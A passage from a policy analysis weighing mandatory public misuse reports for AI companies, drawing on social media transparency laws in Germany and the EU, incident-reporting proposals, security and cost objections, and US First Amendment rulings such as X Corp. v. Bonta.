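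| Estimate of malicious accounts still open | About 4,000 | About 9,000 |
| Estimated share detected | 60% | 10% |

Chance would affect the estimates, but not enough to hide the difference. The auditor could estimate that Company A has roughly 2,700 to 5,200 malicious accounts still open and that Company B has roughly 7,100 to 10,800. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that companies could estimate how often harm occurs by analyzing a small sample of interactions, with software doing much of the sorting and people making the harder judgments.

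Sampling works much better for common misuse than for rare misuse. If a foreign government's propaganda team had 20 accounts out of a million, about four samples in five would contain none of them. The auditors would also miss some well-disguised accounts, which would make both companies look better than they are. An audit could therefore produce a fairly good estimate of ordinary fraud, but it would provide little information about the espionage cases that get the most attention.

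Researchers in other fields estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. AI companies publish no comparable figure for misuse.

### Reporting rules for social media in Germany and the EU

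Several years of mandatory reporting by social media companies show how hard it is to make figures comparable. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to report every six months on complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 items, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000.

Facebook received more complaints than it reported. It left out those that users made through its ordinary reporting tools, and its separate form for NetzDG complaints was hard to find. YouTube and Twitter had built the NetzDG option into their ordinary reporting tools. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. Facebook maintained that it had complied and that the law was unclear.

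The case shows that a legal duty does not produce comparable figures if companies can interpret the key terms differently. But it also supports mandatory reporting, because Facebook's figure looked implausible only when compared with its rivals' figures, and a regulator had the power to act on it. According to an article in Lawfare, other proposed laws had the same drafting problem, and most gave little detail about what platforms' reports should look like.

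The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to send a public database a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, with the reasons. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analyzed 156 million of these records and found that TikTok made over 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. As with Company A and Company B, readers can't tell from these counts whether TikTok had more harmful content, stricter rules, better detection or a different way of counting.

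In *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) checked 353 million records from eight large platforms against the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers could discover this only because the platforms had to publish in two places.

The European Commission has since prescribed common templates for the transparency reports. Platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025 and published the first reports based on them in early 2026. Both studies predate the templates, so they don't show whether the templates solved the problem. The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, a requirement that a misuse law could copy.

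*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) used the record of social media to design a standard report for AI developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Constructing transparency reporting for AI foundation models*, social media reports generally achieve three of the proposed report's six aims, including putting the data in one place and giving it a clear structure, but have not fully achieved the others, which include standardization and clear methods. The AI report would not necessarily do better on misuse. In the sample version, the entry on enforcement quotes a general statement that Anthropic may warn users, change their settings or suspend them, so a company could complete that part of the form without giving any figures.

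### Whether published figures change what companies do

The transparency index offers some evidence that public comparison affects disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Much of the rise came from a change in method that let companies submit previously unpublished information. Scores fell in 2025, when the questions changed, but companies that saw their draft scores that year responded with corrections and new disclosures, and the average rose by almost ten points from the draft.

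This shows only that companies sometimes disclose more when someone is grading them, not that they become better at stopping fraud or hacking.

Strauss and colleagues offer more relevant evidence from the 2023 federal rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents to investors. They conclude that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked." They write that disclosures have become more timely and comparable, and that companies appear to be putting more resources into cybersecurity. Supporters of misuse reports hope for similar effects, but companies had other reasons to spend more on security in those years, including the attacks.

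AI companies have commercial reasons to care about such figures. Forrester describes a lack of trust as a major obstacle to selling AI to businesses, and a company with visibly poor detection might lose customers. But a law that required only ban totals could discourage detection. If customers treated a high number of bans as a sign of danger, Company A could match Company B's apparently better record by finding 5,000 fewer malicious accounts.

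Misuse reports would have some benefits even if they embarrassed no one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laboratory tests cannot show how people use a model in practice, and that data on real harms would help researchers decide which safeguards to work on. Even imperfect figures could help, as long as readers knew how the companies had produced them.

### What the main proposals would require

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal comes closest to a mandatory misuse report. A company would define each type of harm, explain how it detects that harm, and publish how often the harm occurred. It would also describe its safeguards and enforcement and assess how well they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor hoped companies would do this voluntarily, and wanted legislators to require it if they did not.

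Most other proposals concern incident reports. Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommend mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from other organizations and individuals, and a channel for the public. They also propose an independent board to investigate significant incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a common form with 29 criteria, which countries could use in their own reporting systems. The form does not oblige any company to report.

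*AI incident reporting*, written by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that the UK government build a system for learning about incidents. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers explain in advance why a model does not threaten national security, and then report within 24 hours any event that weakens that argument. GovAI's recommendations also concern incident reporting.

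Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, want lower thresholds than those in the state laws, so that companies report serious warning signs before anyone gets hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymize some of the information. The July 2026 template by Sidhu and colleagues has fields for the system, the harm and the suspected causes, but none for banned accounts. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Strauss and colleagues would add an AI incident category to Form 8-K.

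| Proposal | Would it cover misuse? | Who would see the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, along with other harms | The public |
| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Yes, if it led to harm | An independent outside body |
| OECD common form | Yes, as one of the listed causes of an incident | Depends on who adopts the form |
| Shaffer Shane | Yes, including disinformation and weapons development | The UK government, and possibly the public for incidents in the government's own AI |
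| Ortega | Only if it threatened national security | A government agency |
| Arnold and Llerena | Possibly, but their main concern is the models' own behavior | Government, and the public where appropriate |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Only through a general "user behaviour" option among the causes | An outside body |
| Strauss and colleagues | Only if it mattered to investors | The public |

Wei and Heim's review of nine safety-critical industries helps explain why so few of these proposals involve publication. Reporting systems usually aim either to help an industry learn from its failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Few do both, because people report less candidly when they expect a penalty. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. For misuse, that could mean a public report with audited figures and a private channel for companies to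 give defenders the details they need to recognize an attacker.

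## The case against a mandate: security, cost and compelled speech

Some opponents of a mandate would keep private reporting but drop the public report, because they think publication helps attackers. Others argue that a mandate would make companies less candid, that many developers cannot see how people use their models, or that it would violate the US First Amendment, which protects free speech.

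### Whether publication helps attackers

A misuse report that explains how a company caught one fraudster also shows other fraudsters what to avoid. It can also alert suspects while the police are still collecting evidence. BSA (2024), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, warned in comments on draft US guidance about misuse that public incident reports could do harm if attackers can still exploit the reported weakness. It added that consumers often can't do anything with the information, whereas they can install a patch for faulty software.

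Companies already have a private alternative. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
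- threats, such as attackers who try to break into or manipulate models, and the technical indicators that identify them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

For example, if Anthropic found that someone had a new way around Claude's safeguards, it could tell the other members, who could check their own models for the same weakness. Members could use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or detecting attackers. The Forum also made legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

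The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't describe any of them or say how often companies shared information. The agreement also leaves out much of what misuse reports cover. It defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate models without authorization, so a romance scam or propaganda campaign run through ordinary accounts might not count. The members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

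For cyberattacks, US companies can also use the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It authorizes them to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and the federal government, and protects them from liability for doing so, including under antitrust law. Congress let the Act expire at the end of September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it has lapsed twice, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the next expiry date.

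*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that major business groups want Congress to add a 10-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law to the annual defense bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He first wants a ban on the government pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

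If the Act expires, companies can still share information but lose legal protection for doing so. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. So existing arrangements would probably survive another lapse, but an AI company that has not joined one might wait. Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions to include AI threats such as distillation. Even then, the Act would probably do little for a company that wanted to share details of a propaganda campaign, because it covers cyber threats.

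Security researchers have long argued against relying on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a system can make it harder to attack, but argue that relying on secrecy gives companies a false sense of security and that outsiders who can study a system help find and fix its flaws. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish.

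This argument only partly fits misuse. Once a company has fixed a software flaw, the details are much less useful to attackers, but fraudsters who learn how a company detects them can avoid the pattern it looks for. That is a good reason to keep detection methods secret for as long as they work, but not to hide the number of bans, the type of fraud or the harm to victims. Publication can also help defenders, as it did when OpenAI recognized the "A2Z" operation in Anthropic's public report.

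Under confidential sharing, the public also does not learn how a company behaves. A company could send its competitors excellent information about attackers and still take months to close the attackers' accounts, and its customers would not know.

### Whether a legal duty makes companies less candid

A company that must report all the misuse it finds has a reason to look less hard for it and to let its lawyers write the report. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That information would help prevent the next incident, but it could also help someone sue or prosecute the company.

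The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that the value of private sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that they will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum represents companies that a mandate would cover, and it offers no data. Legislators could avoid part of the problem by requiring a company to report a competitor's tip only if it then finds misuse on its own service.

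The Forum's other warnings apply more to incident reports than to misuse reports. For example, it says that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have not had time to find the root cause. A company that reports its cases every six months would usually have that time.

The usual remedy for defensive reporting is liability protection. In US aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The Forum mentions aviation as an industry with lessons for AI but does not say how much such protections increase reporting.

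The lapses in the 2015 Act are a rough test of whether liability protection affects how much cybersecurity information companies share. If companies shared information only because the law protected them, sharing should have fallen sharply when the protection ended, but Daniel did not see that happen. However, companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. One Senate bill would have applied it retroactively to the lapse.

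AI providers also differ from pilots, who report their own mistakes. A provider mostly reports what its customers did, so it has little to fear from disclosing that it banned a fraud ring. It has much more to fear from admitting that it ignored warnings about the ring for months. If the law protected companies from all liability for anything they reported, victims could lose their chance of compensation. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them sue over the company's conduct and prove it from other records.

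No such rule exists yet for misuse reports. The White House task force's November talks on liability produced no new legal protection, according to EconoTimes, and they concerned companies that suffer AI-powered attacks, in sectors such as banking and energy. Even good protection would only make AI providers less afraid of what they find. A law would need to set a minimum level of monitoring or require audits to make them look for misuse.

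### Cost, open models and users' privacy

BSA argued that developers often cannot monitor a model after they release it, and that what they can see depends on how they supply it:

| How the developer supplies the model | What the developer can see, according to BSA |
|---|---|
| Through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model on the developer's servers | Some of the activity, but not always its context |
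| As part of another company's online software | Less, and typically not who that company's customers are |
| Installed on a customer's own machines | Nothing after delivery |
| As an open model that anyone can download | Nothing, including who is using it |

BSA concluded that businesses that use AI systems are often better placed to monitor misuse. It also said many online software companies have promised not to look at their customers' data. In those cases, the only party able to see the misuse may be the final customer, who may also be committing it.

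This is a strong argument against requiring developers to report all misuse of their models, but a weaker one against requiring them to report on services they run themselves. OpenAI, a BSA member, had been publishing misuse reports for about seven months when BSA sent its comments. A law could cover only the services a provider hosts, and require the provider to list any other ways it supplies its models. A developer of open models would then write "not monitored" instead of a zero that readers might mistake for a clean record. Cloud companies could report on the open models they host, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

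BSA also warned that overlapping reporting rules would burden companies, especially startups and other small firms, but it did not estimate the cost, which would probably vary a lot. Anthropic already publishes the number of accounts it bans, so putting those figures into a standard form should be cheap. A small company without investigators would have to hire some or pay another firm to do the work. Legislators could exempt small companies, as California did in a social media reporting law that applied only to companies with annual revenues of at least $100 million. But an exemption could become a problem if people banned by large providers moved to small ones.

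Closer monitoring would also reduce users' privacy, because finding more misuse usually means examining more of what people type. In the audit of Company A described earlier, an auditor who examined 10,000 open accounts would find about 40 malicious ones, but would also look closely at about 9,960 accounts whose owners had done nothing wrong. A sample of 1,000 would affect fewer people but contain only about four malicious accounts, too few for a reliable estimate.

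Auditors could reduce the intrusion by removing names and letting software choose which conversations people read, but they would then miss anything the software failed to flag. A law that required providers to publish only the number of bans would need no extra monitoring, but that number alone could mislead readers.

### The First Amendment and California's AB 587

When a US law makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

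- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures, and most laws pass it.

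The closest precedent for misuse reports concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, and if so, how. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. A company that left out or misrepresented information could be liable for up to $15,000 per violation per day.

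X, formerly Twitter, sued in 2023. A district court applied the *Zauderer* test and refused to block the law, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The judges reasoned as follows:

1. The category reports were not commercial speech. They were not advertisements and did not propose a sale, and companies had no economic motive to write them.
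2. The reports would reveal companies' opinions on contested political questions, such as whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. A company could answer that it had no definition, but this did not make the reports commercial.
3. Because the law dictated the content of noncommercial speech, strict scrutiny applied.
4. The law probably failed that test, because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways. For example, it could have asked companies whether they moderated a category without asking them to define it. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

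The court ordered a preliminary injunction against the parts of the law that used these categories. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts. The court did not decide whether the state could make companies publish their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, criticized the judges for suggesting alternatives that they admitted might also be unconstitutional.

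### Whether counts of banned accounts are different

The number of accounts a company bans is a fact about its own service, and reporting it does not require an opinion on a political subject. The Ninth Circuit contrasted AB 587 with a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" about moderation without mentioning controversial topics. It did not rule on whether a state can require such statistics, but a requirement to report total bans would probably be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than the AB 587 reporting requirement.

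A law that required only numbers could still be blocked as compelled speech. The parts of AB 587 that the court blocked included a requirement to report counts sorted into the state's categories. Two of those categories, disinformation and foreign political interference, are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic call influence operations, so requiring a count of accounts banned for "disinformation" would probably raise the same legal problem. Requiring counts for fraud and malware should be easier to defend, because these categories are less politically contested and criminal law already covers much of both.

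For propaganda, legislators could instead ask about conduct, such as how many accounts a company banned for inventing journalists or running networks of fake accounts. The company would not have to say whether the messages were true. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that each company define its own types of harm, but requiring this by law could be risky because AB 587 also asked for definitions.

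Requiring case summaries would be harder to defend than requiring totals. A company that says the Russian government probably ran a campaign is making a judgment on a political matter. A law could require the dates, the number of accounts and the action the company took, and let the company decide whether to say who was responsible.

A duty to assess risks could also fail in court. A California law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit concluded that this requirement "falls well short of satisfying strict First Amendment scrutiny", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A company might therefore challenge a required estimate of undetected misuse by arguing that experts dispute the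 method.

The Ninth Circuit is now considering California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law as it took effect at the start of 2026, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient test, and warned that xAI might still win.

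California told the appeals court in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that xAI argued its case on 18 November and that the judges had not published a decision by 28 November.

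If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Bernal, supporters of misuse reports could argue that businesses would use the figures to compare providers. The judges in the X case were skeptical of such reasoning. They said information does not become commercial just because it might influence a customer, and gave the example of a law requiring companies to disclose their managers' political affiliations. The Ninth Circuit's coming decision will not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are outside the circuit, and the First Amendment does not limit what the EU can require.

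### A public report and a confidential channel

Legislators could divide the information into two tiers. The public would get totals and delayed case summaries. Other providers, security firms and the authorities would get the technical indicators and other sensitive details in confidence.

Suppose a provider finds a fraud ring in March. It bans the accounts, immediately gives the ring's web addresses to other providers, and tells the police. Its July report includes the accounts in the total but doesn't describe the case, because the police are still investigating. The January report can then describe the type of fraud, the number of accounts and how long the provider took to act, without revealing the signals it still uses to find similar groups. The law would need to set a maximum delay, perhaps a year unless a court extended it. Otherwise, companies or officials could postpone reporting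 embarrassing cases indefinitely.

This design answers most of the security objection, since attackers would learn little from totals and old cases. BSA itself accepts that regulators may need sensitive information, as long as they keep it confidential. The design would make companies more candid only if the law also limited how plaintiffs and regulators could use the confidential reports. It would not reduce costs, because companies would have to report through two channels, and it would not reveal misuse of models that people run on their own machines. Its effect on privacy would depend on how much monitoring or auditing the law required.

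Totals sorted by conduct would be the easiest part of the mandate to defend under the First Amendment, while the case summaries would be more vulnerable. Legislators could write the law so that the requirement to publish totals would stay in force if a court struck down the summaries. The Ninth Circuit could not tell whether the rest of AB 587 should survive without the category reports, and sent that question back to the district court.
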